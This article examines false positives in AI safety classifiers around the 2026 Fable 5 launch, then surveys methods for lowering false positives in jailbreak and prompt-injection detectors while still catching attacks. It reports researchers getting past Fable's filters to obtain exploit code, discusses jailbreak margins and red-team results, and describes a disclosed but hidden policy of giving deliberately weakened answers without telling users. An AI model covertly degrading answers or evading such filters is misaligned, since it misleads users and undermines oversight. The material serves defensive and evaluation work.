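Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. When Fable's classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It estimated that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

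That estimate comes from the company's own early data. It is not a false positive rate, because it includes correct flags. It also counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's newer classifier flagged in its earlier trial. The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic later said that it had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could expect a fallback nearly every time, while a novelist would rarely see one.

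The Register asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer, so its article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* calls it unclear whether the true false positive rate was above or below 5%. The answer depends on what is counted. If Anthropic's estimate was right, fewer than 5% of all sessions contained a false positive. The rate among harmless questions about biology must have been far higher.

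Complaints don't show how common false positives are either. The Register cites estimates of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If 18 million people each had one session, a fallback rate just under 5% would affect almost 900,000 of them. Even a much lower rate would lead many users to post screenshots on social media.

### "What is protein?" and "Hello"

On 10 June, a journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the service switched to the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer later that week, according to the newsletter's article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This is better evidence than most of the complaints because a named publication gives the exact question and tried it more than once. It shows that the filter flagged a basic biology question, but not how often this happened or whether Anthropic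 changed the filter between attempts. The article also claims that Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. One question can't establish that, although the breadth of the biology filter makes it plausible.

Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable refused inputs like "Hello". A greeting contains nothing that should trigger a biology or cybersecurity filter, so the word itself may not have been the cause. When someone types "Hello" into a coding agent, the model also receives the agent's standing instructions, and possibly stored memory, earlier turns and files from the user's project. A disease modeller's files could easily mention pathogens. This explanation is unconfirmed in Famulare's case, but a screenshot showing only a greeting and a refusal can't rule it out.

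A user could test this by sending the same greeting from an empty folder in a new session with memory turned off. If the flag disappeared, the user could add the files and the memory back one at a time to see which had caused it, repeating each step several times to guard against chance.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic test that used harmless questions on many subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The test sent them to Fable through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and measured the fraction the filter blocked. Opus 4.8 served as a control. If Opus answers a question that Fable's filter blocks, a software fault or a badly formed question is unlikely to be the cause. According to the study, its rates describe a single moment, because Anthropic can adjust the filter on its servers without changing the model. Exam questions also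 differ from what people normally ask, so even an exact rate on MMLU would not predict the rate for ordinary users.

### A safeguard that users could not see

The loudest complaints were about a different safeguard. If a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in Fable's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests. The passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, lists three methods: altering the prompt, applying steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction) and retraining a small part of the model.

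Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic was planning to weaken around 30% of the answers they received. Companies and laboratories that build language models probably send much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

People who get a refusal know to rephrase or try another tool, but they may believe a weakened answer. Users also can't report a false positive they never notice, so neither they nor Anthropic could easily have checked the 0.03% figure. Fortune (2026) reported critics' objection that a tool should either do what someone asks or say that it won't. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and academics worried that they could no longer trust their own tests of the model.

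Anthropic reversed the decision late on 10 June, a day after the launch. Flagged requests of this kind would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason. In statements that Willison reproduced, the company apologised and explained that it had originally chosen a hidden safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore takes time to make robust, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and so produces very few false positives.

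The first part of this reasoning is sound and matches Barreno and colleagues' 2006 observation that attackers learn from every denial. But it leaves out that hiding a filter, even if this reduces false positives, makes the remaining ones more harmful and harder to find. If Anthropic was right about the tradeoff, the visible version would have to flag more harmless requests than the hidden one. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals altogether would be much better.

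### Stricter in July, looser in August

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's filters and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the tradeoff was that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company published no figure for the increase.

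Anthropic had also tested how much the technique helped attackers. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, programmers got more false positives so that Fable would stop doing something other models could already do. This incident is weak evidence for a wider filter, though there may have been other good reasons to have one.

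On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version of the biology filter that, in the company's own tests, cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that staff rewrote the rules for which biology requests to block, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help students. It still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, which by then was Opus 5.

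A drop in fallbacks doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in false positives. The table shows two ways a hypothetical 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update could have fallen by 85%.

| | Before | After, if the filter improved | After, if it only became laxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 900 | 50 | 150 |
| Dangerous requests flagged | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

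The filter still catches every dangerous request in the middle column, where false positives fall by 94%, and catches none in the last column, where they fall by 83%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. This makes a result close to the middle column more likely, but nobody outside the company can tell how close without a true positive rate.

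The 85% reduction also applies only to biology. If biology had caused 40% of all fallbacks, the update would have reduced the total by 34%. It would not have helped a programmer whose debugging session kept falling back after July.

Anthropic also uses "false positive" in more than one sense. Its August post defines the term as a flag on content outside the topics the company has chosen to block. By that definition, a flag on a toxicologist's harmless question is correct because toxicology is a blocked topic, though the toxicologist would consider it a mistake. Elsewhere in the post, the company says its blanket block on biology produces many false positives, by which it means flags on harmless questions within a blocked topic.

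Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the September version of the model, claims that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. It attributes part of this to a policy change that lets users have the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Allowing these requests helps the people who make them, even if the classifier is no better at recognising attackers.

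A newer model can also block more questions than its predecessor. Opus 5 does not switch to another model for biology questions. Opus 5.5, its more capable successor, has biology classifiers similar to Fable's and sends questions about virology or toxicology to Opus 5. A toxicologist who upgraded could therefore get Opus 5's answers, along with a notice.

### How fallback changed benchmark scores

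The fallbacks also created a problem for organisations that test models, because some of the answers under Fable's name came from Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares how several testers dealt with this. Testers using the API received a refusal and could either retry the question on Opus or count it as wrong. In Claude Code, testers received an answer either way, and a separate log recorded the switch. A tester who didn't search the log would have credited Fable with the weaker model's answers.

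| Tester and test | What happened to refused questions | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Opus 4.8 answered | 64.9 |
| Vals AI, overall index | Opus 4.8 answered | 75.14% |
| Vals AI, overall index | counted as wrong | 74.92% |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.8 answered | 93.18% |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | counted as wrong | 55.56% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Opus 4.8 took over | 22.0% |
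| Agents' Last Exam | left out | 22.8% |

In Vals AI's tests, the effect of counting refusals as wrong depended on the subject. It lowered Fable's score on the overall index by only 0.22 points, because the filters flagged little of the economically useful work that the index covers. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, it moved Fable from second place to 94th.

The GPQA scores also give a rough measure of the filter's errors. Opus raised the score by 37.6 points, and it can only have done so on questions that Fable's filter had refused, so the filter refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because Fable answered the remaining 55.6% correctly. An exam question with a published answer gives a weapons maker very little, so nearly all of these refusals were false positives. About four in ten is a far more informative result than any screenshot, although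 it applies to science exams in June and not to ordinary use. (Vals AI separately reported that Fable refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions it tried.)

On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching to Opus partway through. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus took over. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the tasks Fable completed alone (23.8%) as on the whole exam (24.0%). This suggests that the switch lowered Fable's score. However, the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks had gone to Opus, the combined score would be about 21%, not the published 22%.

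Both ways of scoring are valid. Someone choosing a model for a hospital needs to know how the filtered service performs, while someone studying how fast AI is advancing needs to know the model's own ability. Neither can tell from a single score labeled "Fable 5" which of these was measured. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first, but about 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus, so the score reflects both models.

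Anthropic also began keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to help it find and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, an independent tester that keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on the model under those terms.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Another of Anthropic's monitors produces false positives that users never see. In October 2026 the company described self-assessment, a system it had been running since June. After Claude replies, the system prompts it to judge whether the conversation is safe in a short assessment, which can include the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. According to Business Today, the system covers a large part of Claude's traffic, on every model since Fable 5. It does not block anything, but Anthropic uses the assessments for monitoring and later review, and may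 keep flagged conversations for investigation.

Anthropic reports that self-assessment on Fable 5 identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These are the company's own figures, and the 78% measures agreement with a classifier that can also make mistakes. A harmless chemistry lesson flagged by both systems would raise the agreement rate, even though it should count as an error.

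Business Today does not say what the 1% is a share of. It most naturally means that self-assessment flags 1% of the conversations that the expensive classifier labels harmless. Suppose that classifier flags 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the classifier's. If the 1% were instead the share of self-assessment's flags that are wrong, only about eight flags would be false. Under the first reading, a harmful conversation that self-assessment caught and the classifier missed would also count as a false positive.

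Either rate might be acceptable for a monitor that doesn't interrupt anyone, because a person whose harmless conversation is flagged loses some privacy but still gets the answer. At the first rate, reviewers would need a way to rank the flags before reading them, which may be why the system assigns priorities.

### The argument for a wide margin

Some of Fable's false positives are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

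Filters block some harmless requests partly because people disguise harmful ones. Anthropic points out that dangerous and beneficial biology can involve the same steps. Scientists grow live viruses to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A state weapons programme could present its work as this kind of research, and the filter can check only the text.

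The margin also limits what a jailbreak achieves. If a user finds a wording that gets slightly past the filter, it mostly unlocks requests in the margin, such as routine defensive work, and the dangerous ones stay blocked. Anthropic considers the known jailbreaks of Fable minor in this sense. Without a margin, an equally small jailbreak could expose something harmful.

Anthropic also argues that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. It judged that frustrating biologists for a while was better, given how catastrophic a biological attack could be. This is a reasonable defence of a broad filter at launch, but it weakens the longer the filter stays broad, and it depends on the fallback model being good enough for biologists' work.

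When flagged requests fall back to a weaker model, false positives do the most harm to experts whose harmless requests look most like dangerous ones. The flag on "What is protein?" attracted the most ridicule, but it did the user almost no harm because Opus 4.8 was surely good enough to answer. A flag does much more harm to a chemist designing a drug, who needs the stronger model because the problem is hard. Anthropic concedes that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", and the August update did not change that.

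Security researchers have the same difficulty. Companies have to find the holes in their own software before intruders do, but at launch Fable's filters blocked ambiguous requests such as searches for vulnerabilities. The rules on Opus 5 and 5.5 are narrower. Users can scan source code for vulnerabilities, but writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and scanning compiled programs may cause a fallback. Someone testing a purchased program usually has only the compiled version, so their legitimate request is the same as an intruder's.

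Anthropic has since advised other developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company argues that refusal rates alone give an incomplete picture of safety, because a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well while failing people in a crisis. Anthropic's own figures for Fable don't yet follow this advice. For the August update, it published the change in fallbacks but neither rate.

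### Access for verified users

The text of a request often doesn't show whether it came from a toxicologist or a poisoner, so Anthropic has begun to consider who is asking. People whose defensive security work keeps getting blocked by the filters can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to several Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced another programme, developed with the US government, for scientists who need the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it is also working to take account of trust signals from ordinary accounts.

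Knowing who is asking can reduce false positives because some groups send fewer malicious requests than others. Suppose one in 50 flagged toxicology questions from the general public were malicious, but only one in 5,000 from approved laboratories. Blocking the laboratories' flagged questions would then stop about 100 times as many harmless questions for each malicious one. The operator could raise the blocking threshold for the laboratories without changing it for anyone else.

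These programmes don't cover everyone the filters wrongly block. The life sciences programme is for organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may not qualify. Access can also lag behind model releases. According to Anthropic's help page, Opus 5.5 is not available in the Cyber Verification Program, so a verified security team that wants fewer restrictions has to use Opus 5.

Exemptions from the filters also depend on the quality of the vetting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a report by Anthropic, about 50,000 contractors had access to Claude with those filters off and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concluded that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its classification of chemical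 and biological threats. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so investigators had to go back to the raw transcripts.

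## Reducing false positives without missing attacks

Verification programmes help only the people a company has approved. To reduce wrongful blocking for everyone else, a developer has to change the filter itself and then check that it still catches attacks. This requires testing on both attacks and harmless prompts, because attacks alone won't reveal new false positives, and a filter that blocks nothing would get a perfect score on harmless prompts.

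### Testing one feature at a time

Suppose a developer suspects that the word "ignore" causes false positives. Comparing prompts that contain the word with prompts that don't would not isolate its effect, because the two groups probably also differ in topic and length. A paired test changes one thing within the same prompt and includes a control version with a similar but neutral change.

| Version | Text |
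|---|---|
| Original | How do I merge two spreadsheets? |
| Suspect word added | How do I merge two spreadsheets and ignore the blank rows? |
| Control | How do I merge two spreadsheets and keep the blank rows? |

For example, the developer might write 200 such sets and find that the filter flags 6 originals, 30 versions with "ignore" and 10 controls. A longer prompt about blank rows would account for four of the 24 extra flags on the "ignore" versions, and the word itself for about 20, or 10 percentage points. Without the controls, the developer would have put the word's effect at 12 points.

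The totals can also hide changes in opposite directions. If the number of flags rises by 20, "ignore" may have turned 20 passes into flags, or 25 passes into flags and 5 flags into passes. The developer should count both kinds of change and run some texts twice, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that some guard models change their verdicts even when only the spacing differs. The developer should also test real attacks at the same threshold. Measuring false positives at a threshold of 0.9 and missed attacks at 0.5 makes a filter look better than it can perform at either setting.

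PIDS-Bench, the test collection by Shire and Kim, includes an experiment that comes close to this design. They altered each of 333 harmless prompts in three ways. Their DeBERTa classifier flagged 71.9% of the prompts when wrapped in JSON (a format for structured data), 79.6% when surrounded by other text, and 91.8% when placed after an opening that resembled a system prompt. It had flagged only 38.3% of the larger set from which the prompts came, so all three changes seem to have made it much more likely to flag harmless prompts. The experiment has no neutral control, but the surrounding text comes closest to one, and it produced most of the increase. The opening that resembled a system prompt added only about 12 percentage points more.

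A test needs enough harmless prompts to measure a low false positive rate. If a filter flags none of n harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A filter that flags none of the 339 NotInject sentences could therefore still flag up to about 0.9% of similar sentences. To show that a filter's rate is below 0.05%, a developer would need to test about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single flag.

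### Moving the threshold

The quickest way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold. The table shows how this might affect a hypothetical filter tested on 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks.

| Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 1% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.3% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.05% | 45 |

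Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lets through 100 more harmless prompts and four more attacks, or 25 harmless prompts for each attack. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lets through 25 more of each. But attacks are far more common in this test than on most services. If a service receives one attack for every 10,000 harmless prompts, the first step would let through 2,500 more harmless prompts for each extra attack missed, and the last would let through 100. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed attack can do.

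Lowering a detector's threshold can catch more attacks but also flag more harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim lowered ProtectAI v2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.002, the share of attacks it caught rose from 85.8% to 91.3%, but its false positive rate on harmless security-related prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

An operator can also set a limit on false positives and catch as many attacks as that limit allows. Anthropic's researchers did this for the system in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which had one threshold for prompts and another for replies. They tested pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could wrongly flag at most 5% of single messages from WildChat. It could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the unguarded model's false positive rate on longer WildChat conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless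 prompts that models tend to refuse. Because the limits were separate, a low error rate on ordinary conversation could not offset a high one on difficult prompts.

The operator has to choose the threshold again after every retraining. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five versions performed almost equally well at their own best thresholds, but using one version's threshold on another could have produced very different error rates.

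Adjusting the scores to better match real probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw output by a constant before converting it to a score. With a constant of 2, a raw output of 4 becomes 2, and the score falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The filter is less overconfident, but the text still scores above 0.5, and the ranking of texts doesn't change. Shire and Kim roughly halved DeBERTa's calibration error this way, but its false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 stayed the same.

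They also tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps, looking for one that gave an F1 score of at least 95% on ordinary test data and a false positive rate of at most 10% on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of their three classifiers met both requirements at any threshold tested. At thresholds that met the F1 requirement, DeBERTa's lowest false positive rate averaged 22.6% across the five versions. To do better, the developers would have to change what the classifier had learned.

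### Training on harmless examples that resemble attacks

If a classifier has seen too few harmless uses of a trigger word, the obvious remedy is to add some. The difficulty is knowing which words need them. Li and Liu had the classifier reveal them when they trained InjecGuard, in a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way on attacks and harmless texts.
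2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flags is a false positive.
3. Have a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences that contain one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and check the sentences for anything harmful.
4. Add the sentences to the original training data and train a new classifier from the beginning.

The new sentences made up just over 1% of the training data. Adding them lowered InjecGuard's false positive rate from 35.7% to 12.7% on NotInject and from 18.6% to 14.3% on ordinary text. The share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

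When Li and Liu replaced the last step with further training of the existing classifier on the new sentences, its false positive rate on NotInject fell only to 31.9%. The developer therefore has to do a second full training run, but the finished classifier is no slower. It takes about 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o takes almost eight seconds. GPT-4o had a similar false positive rate on NotInject and caught 79.1% of the attacks.

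Testing tokens one by one can only find words that look suspicious on their own. It would miss an error that depends on two words appearing together, or on a layout such as a table full of links. This may be one reason InjecGuard, under its later name PIGuard, still flagged about a quarter of the README passages in Liu's tests.

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) builds its training examples around particular applications, such as a travel assistant or a Python tutor. Each example combines an ordinary request to the application, a linking phrase and a second instruction. In the attacks, the second instruction is malicious. In the harmless examples, it is a reasonable follow-up, but the linking phrase contains trigger words from NotInject. The classifier can't succeed by flagging every text with a second instruction or a trigger word, because both also appear in harmless examples. A language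 model wrote most of the text, and some of it is odd, such as a harmless request for help with Python that includes the phrase "once that's obeyed".

Kholkar and Ahuja added these examples to most of InjecGuard's training data and trained a separate classifier for each of three applications. On new examples made in the same way, the classifiers missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of harmless texts. ProtectAI v2 missed 23% to 31% of the same attacks and flagged 27% to 49% of the harmless texts.

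The results were much weaker on other test sets. The new detector, CaptureGuard, flagged 21.0% of the NotInject sentences, more than InjecGuard did, even though CaptureGuard's training data included NotInject's trigger words in other sentences. It caught only 54.8% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of injections hidden in documents and other outside material. Training for one application may suit a company that runs only that application, but a company with several products would have to maintain a separate classifier for each. The near-perfect scores also come from test data with the same author as the training data.

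*CAPTURE* also reports that in five of six applications, InjecGuard missed more than 98% of attacks and flagged more than 98% of harmless texts. These figures are hard to believe, because reversing the answers of a detector that is wrong this often would make it nearly perfect. The researchers may have swapped the labels for some models. Their figures for the FMOPS detector also suggest a swap, because they show it flagging nothing, whereas Li and Liu found that it flagged over 90% of both attacks and NotInject sentences. But a swap does not explain InjecGuard's more normal results on the sixth application, so the comparison is best left out of any judgement of InjecGuard.

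### The gap between written prompts and real ones

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench partly to test whether this kind of training helps with harmless prompts from other sources. The main collection has 35,000 labelled prompts. A separate set contains 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour, or that resemble instructions. The researchers wrote 600 of these, in eight groups such as security education, attack analysis and harmless role-play. The other 872 come from three public collections of requests and conversations, and a filter selected them by topic, regardless of whether any detector flagged them. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 and disagreed about whether a prompt was harmless in one case.

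The table gives the false positive rates of the seven detectors at a threshold of 0.5 or their normal setting. Shire and Kim trained the first three, and the rest are ready-made.

| Detector | Prompts written by the researchers | Prompts from public collections |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 31.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 41.0% | 8.3% |
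| DeBERTa-PI | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22.3% | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, smallest version | 9.7% | 23.7% |

Neither kind of prompt was consistently harder. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 flagged relatively few harmless prompts, but they caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the main test. ProtectAI v2 had the best balance between avoiding false positives and catching attacks on public prompts, and it caught 86% of attacks. Its developer has not published its training data, which could include prompts from the same public collections.

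Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless, security-related examples to the training data and retrained the two neural classifiers. Their false positive rates changed as follows:

| Classifier | Written prompts, before | After | Public prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The training almost eliminated errors on the researchers' own prompts but did not measurably improve DeBERTa on the public ones. DistilBERT improved by seven points on the public prompts, but its results varied so much between training runs that this could be chance. A developer who tested only on the researchers' prompts would have thought the training had solved the problem.

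The likely explanation is that the added examples resembled the written test prompts, so the classifiers learned to recognise that style of harmless text. Using more examples of the same kind didn't help. When Shire and Kim varied the number from 100 to 419, the error rate on public prompts showed no trend. The training didn't change F1 scores on ordinary test data, but it slightly lowered them on medical, legal, financial and programming text, from 96.0% to 94.7% for DeBERTa and from 88.9% to 86.2% for DistilBERT.

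Many of the remaining errors involved prompts that give a chatbot a role or tell it to run something. Before the extra training, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with such phrasing and 24.7% of the others. People often ask a chatbot to act as a tutor or an interviewer, and attackers use the same kind of opening. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless prompts from the public collections to the training data. Doing so is the most promising next step because those prompts contain phrasing that real users choose. An operator could also train on harmless requests that its own filter had wrongly blocked, but someone would have to read and label them, which would cost money and reduce users' privacy.

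PIDS-Bench did not test InjecGuard, but its results give reason to doubt that InjecGuard's improvement on NotInject would carry over fully to real requests. Li and Liu used the same language model and the same written instructions to produce both the NotInject sentences and the 1,000 training sentences, with one, two or three trigger words in each. They did not train on NotInject itself, but InjecGuard may still have learned to recognise how that model writes harmless sentences to order. The smaller improvement on ordinary text, from 18.6% to 14.3%, was measured on test sets from other sources, so at least part of the gain seems to be general. That smaller improvement is a much better guide to what an operator could expect than the fall from 35.7% to 12.7% on NotInject.

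### Judging the request together with the reply

A request is sometimes ambiguous until the model answers it. A question about mixing two chemicals might lead to a safety warning or a recipe, and a list of reagents in a reply might belong to a school experiment. An exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then the reply as it is generated, can use both to tell these cases apart.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with Anthropic's older pair of separate classifiers and with two later systems that check in stages. They paid people to attack each system and counted the serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions.

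| System | Compute used by the filter (older system = 100) | Refusals on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier refused about half as many requests as the older pair and had about half the rate of vulnerabilities. It cost 50% more because a larger model read the replies, and that larger model may account for some of the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues did not test a larger reply classifier without the prompt, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of seeing the prompt. The design can't prevent every false positive caused by an alarming question, because the classifier can still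 flag the prompt before the model has written anything. An operator could wait for the reply before deciding, but would then pay for the main model to answer requests that the filter later blocks.

On a like-for-like comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' newer system reduced the refusal rate by about a third, from the 0.073% their table gives for the older design to 0.05%. They emphasise a larger fall, of almost nine tenths, but that starts from 0.38%, the increase in refusals reported for the 2025 system.

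The evidence on missed attacks is also weaker than the rates suggest. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate. A difference that small could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. But the rewards and questions changed between rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models, so the attackers did not face exactly the same task each time.

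### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

In two-stage filtering, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's first version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that average. Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The average fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

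The second stage also removes most of the first stage's false positives. The probe marked 5.5% of exchanges as suspicious, but the complete system flagged only 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The disadvantage is that the second stage can't catch attacks the first misses, so the first needs a low threshold. If the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

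Two checks work best together when they make different mistakes. If both react to the word "toxin", both will wrongly flag a toxicologist's question. Cunningham and colleagues compared how several classifiers ranked attempted jailbreaks. They found that the probe's ranking was less similar to a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings were to each other, so they combined both scores in the second stage, with nearly equal weights. When every system was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the combination missed fewer recorded attacks than either classifier alone.

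The probe needed a special method of training, because it scores a reply while the main model is still writing it. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training applies each conversation's final label to every token, so the shared opening counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and the classifier learns to give it a score of about 0.5. Anthropic's method weights each token by how harmful the probe already thinks the text is:

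weight of token t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's smoothed raw score at token t, τ controls how uneven the weights are, and the sum runs over all the tokens that count. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. Training on the dangerous conversation therefore concentrates on the part that looks dangerous, and the probe can still score the opening as harmless. Any confident alarm in the harmless conversation gets most of the weight and incurs a large penalty. This penalty suits a filter that cuts off the whole reply after a single flag.

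Used alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although all of them flagged the same share of WildChat. An average would hide this weakness. A first check that uses little compute and errs mostly on science does little harm if a second check corrects its mistakes, but it would be a poor choice as a laboratory's only filter.

### Rewriting the policy and retraining

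Some false positives occur because the developer's rules are too broad, and a more accurate classifier would only enforce those rules more consistently. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers make the rules fairly easy to change because the training data come from a constitution, a written list of what to block and allow. In a constitution on chemical weapons, for example, the permitted subjects include common medications, household chemicals and school chemistry, and the blocked ones include obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals.

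A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for each item on both lists. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and apply known ways of disguising requests. The developers mix in harmless requests from contractors, then train the classifier on the result. To allow a new subject, they add it to the permitted list, generate examples and retrain. The permitted list matters because the model uses it to write harmless examples close to the boundary, such as a question about the side effects of a drug next to one about poisoning someone with it.

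Anthropic's first prototype filter, developed mainly with attacks in mind, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers then greatly expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and used more varied training examples, and the refusal rate fell to about 1.74%. They also replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the prototype. About 14% succeeded against the model without classifiers, 0.5% succeeded against the prototype, and even fewer succeeded against the improved filter.

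This is strong evidence that the prototype's false positives were mostly unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the testers had looked for holes in the prototype but had no chance to look for new ones in its replacement. The researchers also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the longer permitted list contributed.

The 2025 chemical-weapons classifier blocked over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It increased compute by 23.7% and raised refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Simply instructing a larger general model to act as the classifier used more compute and added more refusals, which suggests that generating examples and training on them was worthwhile. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter also combined rewritten rules with retraining, but Anthropic did not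 publish its true positive rate.

### Cleaning a copy of the text and using account history

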